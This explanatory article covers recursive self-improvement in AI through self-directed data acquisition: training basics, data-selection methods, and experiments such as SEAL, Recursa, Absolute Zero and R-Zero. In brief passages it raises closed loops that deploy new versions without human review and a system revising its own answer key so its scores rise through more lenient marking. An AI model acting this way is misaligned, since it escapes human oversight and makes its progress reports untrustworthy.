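# Recursive self-improvement through self-directed acquisition of data and knowledge

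## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself by acquiring data?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. In self-directed data acquisition, a system chooses which examples to find, request or generate. Because AI systems learn from examples, this gives the system some control over what it becomes able to do next. The process becomes recursive if the system also gets better at choosing examples, since it can then choose better ones to learn from.

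In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good reasoned that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI systems improving AI systems drive a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky later introduced the term "seed AI" for a starting system that can improve its own intelligence, including by changing its own architecture. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns a feedback process in technological development. That process can run through a whole research operation, including people, automated tests and data centres, rather than just a single program rewriting its code.

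### How a language model is made

Most of the systems in this debate are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

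The first stage is pretraining. Developers run an enormous body of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) puts the size of standard text collections at hundreds of gigabytes to more than a hundred trillion tokens. Nobody has to label this text, because the next token serves as the answer.

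In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or from running a computer program's tests. A procedure that checks whether an output is right is called a verifier. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes a number of the past year's gains, particularly in coding and mathematics, to training on answers that can be checked automatically. The training material at this stage comes from the model's own attempts, sorted by the verifier, whereas people wrote most of the text used in pretraining.

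Finally, the model goes into use, usually inside other software that lets it search the web, run code and keep notes between sessions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this software the harness. A model inside a harness, pursuing a goal by repeatedly observing and acting, is an agent. An agent can therefore gain knowledge in two ways, either of which can make it more capable. Training can build the knowledge into the model's weights, or the harness can leave the weights unchanged and store the knowledge in a memory that the model reads when a task calls for it.

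### The inputs a system could influence

An AI system's capability depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, or to test research ideas. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead lists data, specialised labour and compute as what developers need. Algorithms come largely from that labour, and an AI system that does research would be supplying such labour.

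*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates how fast some of these inputs have grown. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third of the previous year's. The report rounds the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", and stresses that each factor is uncertain.

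An AI system could influence compute, algorithms and data, though not equally fast. Compute is the hardest to increase. Software can help design a chip, but as Genewein and colleagues note, nobody can speed up manufacturing arbitrarily. A system that can write and test code can work on algorithms, although trying out a new training method also takes compute. Data is the easiest to obtain, since an agent with a browser can look things up, an agent that can run code can record what happens, and any language model can write text.

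Genewein and colleagues treat data as a separate route to recursive self-improvement and call it "memetic", by analogy with human culture. One generation of a system leaves behind reusable products such as proofs, software tools and notes, and the next generation learns from them while the model's design stays the same. They argue that humans owe more of their recent gains in capability to this kind of accumulation than to genetic change. The analogy has a limit, because synthetic data (training data that a model produces) takes compute to generate and more compute to check.

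### Four things that go by the name of self-improvement

Researchers use the word "self-improvement" for several different achievements, and it is easy to claim a more ambitious one than was demonstrated. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of how well researchers test such claims, carefully distinguishes these achievements.

The most modest form of self-improvement is correcting one answer. A model drafts a solution, finds a mistake and fixes it, but starts the next task from the same point as before. A more lasting form keeps a change, such as new weights, a saved note or a new tool, that affects later tasks, though not necessarily for the better. A system goes further when it improves its improver, the part that proposes, tests and accepts changes to the system. A better improver produces better successors from the same starting point on the same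 budget. The most demanding form is gains that grow from round to round, with each new improver beating its predecessor by a widening margin.

A survey from November 2026 offers a compact way to write this down. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

*k* counts versions of the system. *X* is the target, which is whatever the round modifies: a single answer, the model's weights, the harness, the tasks the system practises on, or the improver itself. Φ (phi) is the feedback, which might consist of test results, error messages, human ratings or another model's judgement. *I* is the improver, which takes the current target and the feedback and returns the next version of the target.

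In an ordinary training process, the subscript *k* on the improver is unnecessary, because the same procedure runs in every round and only the target changes. Recursive self-improvement requires the improver at round *k*+1 to be better than the one at round *k*. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes the usual situation in existing systems: "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". Roman Yampolskiy drew a similar distinction in 2015, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). He used "weak" for systems that optimise within a fixed method, which he expected to run into diminishing returns, and "strong" for those that raise their capacity to improve.

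### One round, in organic chemistry

Suppose a model handles most science questions well but is weak at organic chemistry. (The scores in this example are invented.) The system attempts a few hundred practice problems with known answers and gets 40% right. It then sorts its mistakes to produce the feedback, Φ, which is a diagnosis that it usually has the right atoms in the right order but gets their three-dimensional arrangement (stereochemistry) wrong.

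To get material, the system could search textbooks and papers for passages on stereochemistry, or it could write new problems with worked solutions. Either way, it has to filter the results. A simple program can reject any solution in which a carbon atom has five bonds or the product contains atoms that weren't in the starting materials. But the program can't determine whether a chemically possible molecule is the one the reaction actually yields, so the system needs a reference work, a laboratory result or a more knowledgeable model to check that.

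Training on the remaining material changes the system's weights. The system then scores 55% on a held-out test, whose problems were not used to choose the training material or settings.

These steps follow the cycle that Yang and colleagues describe: acquire data, select from it, train, and evaluate throughout. They also include a stage for refining answers while the model is in use. Parts of this cycle already exist. Liu and colleagues describe CoEvolve, which searches records of an agent's past attempts for forgotten skills and the limits of its ability, then generates new tasks from them. CoDA turns diagnosed failures into programs that generate practice scenarios targeting those weaknesses.

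The chemistry example is not yet recursive. The model got better at chemistry and kept the improvement, but for the process to be recursive, it would also have to get better at choosing what to learn from, which includes diagnosing its errors, finding or writing material, and filtering it. Suppose the system also discovers that it learns more from solutions containing one deliberate mistake than from textbook passages, and it rewrites its procedure for producing material. The process has become recursive if the model improves more in the next round with the new procedure than it would have with the old one.

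The case is less clear when one model both constructs the tasks and solves them, as in several systems that Liu and colleagues list. Training such a model on chemistry also changes the model that constructs the tasks, whether or not anyone intended it, and the change could be for the worse.

We cannot tell which has happened from the scores alone. If a second round lifts the model from 55% to 62%, after a first-round gain of fifteen points, the improver may have deteriorated, or it may have got better while the easy mistakes ran out. Chen and colleagues prove in the auditing study that if each state of the system only ever appears with one improver, no amount of data from ordinary runs can separate these explanations without further assumptions. A "swap test" can separate them. It runs the old improver and the revised one for one round each, both starting from the original model at 40% and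 with the same budget, then compares the two resulting models on a held-out test. If the old improver reaches 55% again and the revised one reaches 60%, the improver got better, at least from that starting point. Showing that the gains compound would require a growing gap across a series of such tests.

### How much autonomy "self-directed" implies

An AI system can be said to improve itself by acquiring data even when people control much of the process. In the most cautious arrangement, people approve a list of textbooks and databases, and the system chooses only what to study from it. A system with more freedom might search the open web or write its own problems, while an expert, such as a chemist, reviews each batch before training. In the least restricted arrangement, the system picks the subject, gathers the material, trains on it, tests the result and deploys the new version with no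 human review.

Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers sorts this range by who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite drives the improvement, and people audit the outcome and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers fall into the human-on-the-loop category. Even a closed loop can use outside components. Yang and colleagues allow teacher models and verifiers in a self-improving system, provided the learning runs automatically once it starts.

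Setting the goal is a further kind of autonomy. *ZGCM-1* (2026) grades AI research work on five levels. At level four, a system plans and carries out work towards objectives that people define, and at level five it also finds the objectives. If a person had chosen organic chemistry for the model, the example above would reach level four at most.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much the AI must do itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has not reached that point and that its models still fall well short of people at choosing goals. Genewein and colleagues require only that AI contribute to its own research and development in a repeating cycle, and they think weak loops of this kind are arguably already running. Some of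 the disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from people using different definitions.

Autonomy is also distinct from progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates a system's autonomy from the share of its potential gains that makes later research more productive. That share is small if a highly autonomous system's outputs fail evaluation, and it can be large in a process that involves many people if they assess and adopt AI contributions efficiently.

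None of this explains what "self" refers to, a question Salvaggio raises. The objection builds on a point from the survey of 1,250 papers that anyone who sets up such a loop is betting that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgement. Something has to generate and change that signal. Salvaggio argues that present models cannot generate signals of the same quality across the layers of their architecture, so "self" refers to a particular automated substitute used for a particular task.

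Genewein and colleagues say in a footnote that "self" is purely structural, meaning only that the process refers back to itself, and that "recursive auto-improvement" would work as well. The system therefore doesn't need a self in the psychological sense. The footnote does much less to settle the practical question of where the system ends. In the example, chemists wrote the textbooks and supplied the answers to the practice problems, and programmers wrote the check on carbon bonds. Very little of that round was self-improvement if the system is only the model's weights. Counting the whole laboratory and its staff as part of the system would mean that AI laboratories were improving themselves long before language models could help.

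The most important decision in drawing the boundary is probably which side the answers to the practice problems fall on. If chemists supply the answers, the system improves against a standard it cannot change. Chen and colleagues call this bounded self-refinement in their survey. If the system can also revise the answers, the process becomes open-ended, and its score may rise only because the marking has become more lenient.

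## How can a model choose what to learn from existing sources?

The chemistry model in the last section had diagnosed a weakness in stereochemistry and needed material to learn from. Suppose it has access to ten million documents but can train on only ten thousand. It scores each document by how much it expects the document to improve its performance, acquires the highest-scoring ones, trains on them or stores them for later lookup, and measures the improvement on a held-out test. If high-scoring documents produce little improvement, the scoring rule needs changing.

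Most of the difficulty is in scoring the documents. The sure way to measure a document's value is to train two copies of the model, one with the document and one without, but doing this for ten million documents would take too much compute. Practical scoring rules replace the experiment with estimates that require less computation.

### Scoring a document before learning from it

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner picks its own examples, traditionally by deciding which unlabelled ones a person should label next. A common rule is to pick the examples on which the model is most uncertain. For an example *x* with possible answers *y*, the uncertainty is

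$$U(x) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and *p* for the probability it gives each answer. If a molecule could have either of two mirror-image forms and the model gives each 50%, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the model gives one form 99%, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits, and a chemist's label would probably add little.

A document has no single answer to be uncertain about, so the usual stand-in is the model's loss on it, meaning its average surprise per token:

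$$\ell(d;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in document *d*, and *w* with subscript *t* is the token at position *t*. A loss of 3 bits means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of one in eight. Perplexity, a common term in this research, is 2 to the power of the loss.

High loss has an obvious flaw as a guide. A page of random digits has a very high loss, and no amount of study will make the next page of digits easier to predict. Learning progress avoids this by measuring how fast the loss is falling:

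$$P(s) = \ell(s;\theta_{\text{before}}) - \ell(s;\theta_{\text{after}})$$

The model trains briefly on some pages from a source, and *s* is a set of fresh pages from the same source. Progress is near zero for noise and for material the model has already mastered. But progress can be high on material that nobody needs the model to know.

Influence ties the score to a purpose. It estimates how much the loss *L* on a set of target questions would change if the model trained on the document. One training step moves the weights a small distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers the document's loss. To a first approximation, the effect on the target questions is

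$$L\big(\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(d;\theta)\big) - L(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(d;\theta)$$

The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, a list of numbers showing how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. The dot product multiplies two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A large positive product means that training on the document moves the weights in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target questions.

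The rules can lead to completely different choices. In this example, which uses invented figures, a model can choose from three documents: a chemical catalogue with scrambled digits, a history of the dye industry, and a set of worked stereochemistry problems. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has only two weights. The gradient on the target questions is (2, 1), and η is 0.01.

| Document | Loss now | Learning progress | Gradient | Predicted fall in target loss |
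|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled catalogue | **6.0** | 0.0 | (1, −2) | 0.00 |
| History of dyes | 3.0 | **0.5** | (−1, 3) | 0.01 |
| Stereochemistry problems | 2.0 | 0.2 | (2, 0) | **0.04** |

A model would choose the catalogue if it selected by uncertainty, the history if it selected by learning progress, and the stereochemistry problems if it selected by influence. The influence of the stereochemistry problems is 0.01 × (2×2 + 1×0) = 0.04.

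Influence seems like the right way to choose documents, but it requires computing a gradient for every candidate. It also requires a set of target questions, which can then no longer serve as a held-out test. Because it scores documents one at a time, two near-copies of a useful document both score highly, even though the model would learn almost nothing from the second.

Choosing examples by their estimated influence on the model can take more compute than the training itself. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. The model averaged 28.8 on eight tests before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool. Training on 10,000 random examples brought it to 31.9. An influence method called LESS brought it to 33.6, but choosing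 the examples took ten times as many GPU hours as the final training.

Loss takes much less compute, and selecting by it can work if the method accounts for noise. The best selection method in the same study chose examples with high loss, then discarded those with the very highest because they were probably incoherent. Raw web pages contain far more junk, so researchers have often kept the pages with low perplexity instead.

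### From filtering the web to steering the crawler

A pretraining pool can hold billions of pages, so developers need a score that takes almost no compute per page. In 2024, it became common to use a large model or a set of good examples to define quality once, then train a small classifier to apply that definition to every page.

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A small classifier learned to imitate the ratings and then scored FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens. The scoring took 6,000 GPU hours. Keeping only pages rated 3 or above left 1.3 trillion tokens, named FineWeb-Edu. The researchers then compared models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 350 billion tokens. The filtered text raised the score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of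 school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Filtering also shifted the subject matter towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel.

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared data filters, keeping the model and training procedure fixed so that only the data varied. On a set of 22 basic tasks, a reproduction of an existing rule-based collection scored 27.5. Adding a filter that kept low-perplexity pages raised the score to 29.0, while asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. The highest score, 30.2, came from a very simple word-based classifier trained to recognise instruction-and-answer examples and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

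That choice of examples mattered a lot. In larger runs, the same type of classifier led to a score of 41.0 with those examples and 35.7 with Wikipedia articles as the examples of good text. People picked the candidates and ran experiments to find the best one, which most of us would not have guessed.

Both projects filtered pages that a crawler had already collected. *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025) selects pages during the crawl, by choosing which links to follow. Ordinary crawlers favour pages that many others link to, but this is a weak indicator of their value for training. Craw4LLM starts from 10,000 random pages, scores every newly discovered page with the DCLM classifier, follows the links on the 10,000 best, and repeats until it has 20 million pages. This works because high-scoring pages tend to link to other high-scoring pages.

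Yu and colleagues simulated the crawl on a stored snapshot of 900 million pages. As a reference, they trained a model on pages drawn from the top tenth of the snapshot, as ranked by the same classifier. A model trained on Craw4LLM's pages, which made up 2.2% of the snapshot, reached 95% of the reference model's score.

The paper's other headline figure, 21%, comes from a different comparison, although Yang and colleagues combine the two in their survey. By extrapolation, a crawler that follows link counts would have to collect 96 million pages to match what Craw4LLM achieves with 20 million, which is 21% as many. This somewhat overstates the saving, because Craw4LLM has to fetch a page before scoring it. If we count every page it visited, the share is 48%, which is still a real saving, at least in simulation.

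Yu and colleagues call their score "pretraining influence", but it is the DCLM quality score, which doesn't use the gradient calculation above. This matters for self-improvement because a chemistry page gets the same rating whether the model is bad or good at chemistry. These systems therefore don't estimate what the model lacks.

### A model that learns to write its own study notes

A model that finds the right document may still learn little from training on it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on single encyclopedia passages, then asked it questions about them without showing it the passage. Its accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Their system, SEAL, has the model turn each passage into study notes and rewards it for notes that improve its answers after it trains on them.

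SEAL runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. Training on that list produces an updated copy of the model, which answers questions about the passage from memory. In the outer loop, the results of that quiz become the reward for the notes:

$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ beats } \theta \text{ on the questions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

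*SE* is the self-edit, SFT is supervised fine-tuning (further training on given text), and θ′ is the updated weights. The reward therefore measures by experiment roughly what an influence score predicts.

Zweiger and colleagues found the usual reinforcement learning methods unstable here and used a simpler one. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The researchers tested every self-edit with three separate training runs, kept the best one for each passage, and trained the model to write more like those 50. One round took 750 small training runs and about six hours on two high-end GPUs. They ran two rounds, then tested the system on 974 questions about 200 new passages.

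| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and its own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's 0.7-point lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column could easily be chance. The gap between the model's notes before and after the outer loop, 39.7% against 47.0%, is more interesting because it suggests that the model got better at preparing its own training material. But unlike the swap test in the last section, SEAL uses one model both to write the notes and to learn from them, so the outer loop may also have changed how well the model learns from notes.

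In the passage experiment, the researchers chose the training settings. In a second experiment, they let the model choose them for ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The model chose from a menu which rotated or resized copies of the examples to add, how large the training steps should be, and how many times to go through the material. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it and none without an update to the weights. But there were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew a small model could solve with the right settings. Settings designed by people solved all of them. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can learn to configure its own training, but it shows very little about how well the model reasons.

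SEAL also forgets what it learned earlier. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse completely, because each update altered weights that earlier knowledge depended on. The reward had not penalised forgetting. Still, this decline would be a serious problem for a system meant to accumulate knowledge over thousands of rounds.

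SEAL has other limitations. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, and every passage needs ready-made questions, which most documents lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself, but it would then be tested on its own questions. The outer loop's gains also diminished after two rounds. SEAL cannot redesign its own method either. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, whereas SEAL limits it to training data and settings within a fixed template and update procedure.

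### Keeping knowledge outside the weights

Forgetting is one reason to store knowledge as text instead of training it into the weights. An agent that looks something up has to save what it found, as a memory or a written procedure (a "skill"), or it will begin the next task knowing no more than before. The agent can use these notes immediately, and people can check them against the sources. But the agent has to find and reread the right note each time, and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

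*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around such a store and tests it on a simulated law firm whose 9,288 files total about 108 million tokens. The tasks require searching the firm's records and writing a long answer, which passes only if it meets every criterion in a marking scheme. The model's weights and harness stayed fixed, and only the instructions, skills and memories changed.

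In Recursa, agents first study the files in parallel by summarising them, building an index that links back to the originals, and practising on tasks they make up from the material. Agents then attempt 150 training tasks. Other agents, called learners, diagnose the failures and edit the notes, and the system retries the failed tasks and a sample of those it had passed. It keeps an edit only if the edit fixes failures without breaking anything else. Several learners work on different topics in parallel, and the system merges their notes.

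Zhu and colleagues ran this with two models and tested each on 100 tasks that the learners had not trained on.

| Share of test tasks passed | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No stored knowledge | 30% | 35% |
| After studying the files | 33% | 34% |
| After the training tasks | 55% | 46% |

Studying the files barely changed the pass rate, but with the DeepSeek model it cut the number of steps and the amount of text read by roughly a fifth to a quarter. The agents could already search the files, so an index mainly saved them time rather than giving them new information. The larger gains came from attempting tasks and getting feedback. In one task, the agent had to find the latest signed merger containing a "no-shop" covenant, a promise not to seek other buyers. Before learning, it accepted only clauses with that heading. Afterwards it also searched for "Exclusivity" and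 "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it restricted, and found a more recent deal.

The 55% probably overstates the gain a little. With the merged notes, the DeepSeek model passed 51% of the training tasks and 48% of the test tasks. Another round lowered the training score to 49% and raised the test score to 55%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by training score would have picked the earlier one, whose test score of 48% is still well above 30%.

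Recursa doesn't need a stronger model to write its notes, but it does need an outside standard for judging answers. People provided the files, tasks and marking schemes, and the researchers corrected 46 criteria that conflicted with the task or the documents. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, marked the answers. The learners also record observations about how they learn, so their way of learning can change from round to round. However, the scores don't separate the effect of better notes for solving tasks from the effect of better notes for learning, so they can't show whether the learners themselves improved.

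### Agents that assemble whole training sets

In 2026, researchers began giving agents the entire job of selecting data, including designing the scoring rule. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had an agent write programs to choose 2.6% of a pool of 553 million documents for pretraining. They evaluated each program by training small models for about ten minutes on a sample of the documents it chose, and the agent used the result to write the next program.

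The best program by one measure filled a third of the budget at random to keep the material broad. It chose the rest by scoring length, variety of wording and predictability. It gave full credit for predictability only when the wording was varied, which kept repetitive boilerplate from scoring well. This is a sensible fix for a rule that relies on loss alone.

The agent's programs beat the established filters, including the DCLM classifier, but random selection also beat those filters, at least at the largest model size. At that size, models trained on randomly chosen documents predicted unseen text about as well as models trained on the programs' selections. On basic tasks, the better program scored 27.3% and random selection scored 26.1%, a gap comparable to the variation between runs. Random selection probably did this well because people had already filtered the pool heavily, leaving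 little for any selector to gain.

Kang and colleagues gave coding agents ten attempts each to choose 10,000 examples from 665,000, the same task they had set for the influence method LESS. The best agent averaged 33.7, about the same as LESS at 33.6. Since each agent had ten attempts, the fair comparison is with the best of ten random selections, which scored 32.5. The agents ran the process reliably, but they mostly adjusted how many examples to take from each source, and only 27% of the best agent's attempts tried a different kind of rule.

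Giving that agent summaries of published methods barely changed its results. Requiring it to adapt a published method on every attempt raised the share of new kinds of rule to 67% and produced the best result in the study, 34.9, although the average rose only to 34.0. Longer searches also helped. Average scores were still rising after 50 attempts on the same pool, so extra compute can make up for some missing data.

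*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let agents search Hugging Face, a public site where anyone can upload a data set, even one designed to corrupt models trained on it, rather than choose from a prepared pool as the previous agents did. The agents had five rounds to improve a small model in mathematics, coding, finance, medicine and science at once. In each round, an agent wrote down its principles for choosing data, downloaded data, trained the model, and revised the principles based on the scores. A separate set of tests, which the agents never saw, measured the real gain.

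The best agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Opus 5, raised those hidden scores by an average of 2.3 points. The other two agents changed them by +0.6 and −0.3 points. Medicine scores rose by 14.8 points on one base model, while mathematics scores fell by more than four points on two of the three, so learning one subject again made performance in another worse.

In seven of nine configurations, the best round wasn't the last, which is the most relevant result for recursive self-improvement. By the last round, the agents had more experience, a larger pool of data and a full record of what had worked, yet they produced a worse model than in an earlier round. More feedback therefore doesn't automatically lead to better choices. Each run kept the same underlying agent throughout, so this doesn't test what would happen if the improved model made the choices instead.

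*PostTrainBench* (2026) leaves even more to the agent. People specify a base model and a target test, and the agent chooses both the data and the training method. Agents can beat human engineering on narrow tasks with clear scores but don't yet match the broad training that expert teams provide. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes newer agents built for this benchmark, including DataMaster, which keeps a branching record of its attempts to prepare data and a shared store of the resources it has found.

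In all these experiments, people still picked the base model, the budget and the tests, and usually the data pool and most of the training procedure. The tests matter most because every score the agents used to judge data was based on them. An agent could discover that a model was weak at medicine and find data to fix this, but only if people had chosen to test medicine.

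## How can a model learn from data it generates itself?

Training a model on its own writing sounds circular, because everything it writes comes from weights it already has. SEAL's study notes restated a passage from outside the model, but a model that invents a problem, answers it and trains on the answer has no such passage. Training on everything it wrote would mostly reinforce what it already does, including its mistakes.

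A model can learn from its own answers by filtering them with a check, which supplies the new information. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, multiplying proposed factors together is much easier than factoring a large number. So a model can attempt a problem many times, discard the attempts that fail the check, and train on the rest, which are better than its average output.

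### What a checker adds

Suppose a model solves a certain type of problem 20% of the time and makes 16 independent attempts at each one. On average 3.2 attempts are right, and the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$$

With a perfect checker, the model gets a correct solution to 97% of the problems and trains only on correct solutions, even though four in five of its attempts are wrong.

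This assumes that the problems are equally hard for the model. If it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, sixteen attempts solve no more problems than one attempt. Real sets of problems fall between these two cases, so extra attempts help most on problems the model can almost solve.

Most checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, and the model's success rate is *p*, the share of accepted answers that are right is

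$$q = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

| Checker | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Right answers kept, of 16 attempts | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 3.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 10% | 2.9 | 1.3 | 69% |
| Lenient | 96% | 65% | 3.1 | 8.3 | 27% |

The formula implies that *q* exceeds *p* whenever *t* exceeds *f*, so even a poor checker yields better data than the model's average output, as long as it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. But the benefit depends heavily on how hard the problems are. On problems that the model solves only 1% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right drops from 69% to 8% for the fairly accurate checker, because there are so many more wrong answers to let through. A model that moves on to harder problems therefore needs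 a more accurate checker to keep its data as clean as before.

*RLSR* (2025) describes a case close to the middle row. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model from Alibaba, judged its own solutions to simple integration problems, with false acceptance and false rejection rates of roughly 10% each. It still got better at integration, although its false acceptance rate gradually rose during training.

### From board games to written reasoning

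AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The rules of each game determine who won, so the program could check every result instantly and without error. Its opponent improved at the same rate as it did, so the games stayed challenging.

Written reasoning has no such rules. STaR, a method from 2022, instead used problems with known answers. As Chen and colleagues' survey describes it, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem, keeps the reasoning that reaches the known answer, trains on it, and repeats. The check covers only the final answer, so the model can also train on faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. People also have to supply the problems, and two systems from 2025 were designed to remove that requirement.

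### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming tasks and solve them, with Python as the verifier. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of the three parts creates a task:

- In deduction, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
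- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on hidden pairs.

For example, a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates returns 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 3. In abduction, the model can answer with 1, 3 instead of the original list, because Python can confirm that it produces the same output. The system rejects tasks whose programs crash, use risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

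A model that can choose its own tasks could choose trivial ones, so the system rewards it for difficulty. The model attempts each proposed task several times. If *s* is the share of successful attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the model can barely solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts per task, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once, 0.5 for a task solved four times, and 0 for a task never solved.

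The researchers gave the system a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and trained a code-specialised version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights. Its average across coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of the same size that used human-written problems at this stage scored 48.6. Mathematics improved most, from 23.9 to 39.1, even though every training task was about code, but the best model trained on mathematics problems scored 45.8. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 13.2 with 14 billion. A version built on Llama 3.1 gained only 3.2 points and occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers.

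The "zero" in the name doesn't count pretraining, which had already exposed these models to an enormous amount of human writing and code. This training may have produced some of the gain by bringing out abilities the models already had from pretraining. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that researchers are still working out when that is the case.

### R-Zero: labels by majority vote

Python can't check the answers to most questions. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model on mathematics questions with no outside checker. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

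If *p̂* is the share of the Solver's answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward for a question is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. A question on which five of the ten answers agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. This reward, unlike Absolute Zero's, really does peak at middling difficulty. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed. But *p̂* measures agreement, and nothing in the loop measures correctness.

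Huang and colleagues measured correctness separately, using answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference. The table shows the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Self-made labels that were right | First-round Solver's score on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 53% |
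| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 47% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | |

Most of the gain came in the first round. By the third round, more than a third of the labels were wrong. Label accuracy fell partly because the Challenger had learned, as intended, to write harder questions, as the last column shows. But the reward also favours questions on which the Solver's answers are split, where a majority vote is least trustworthy.

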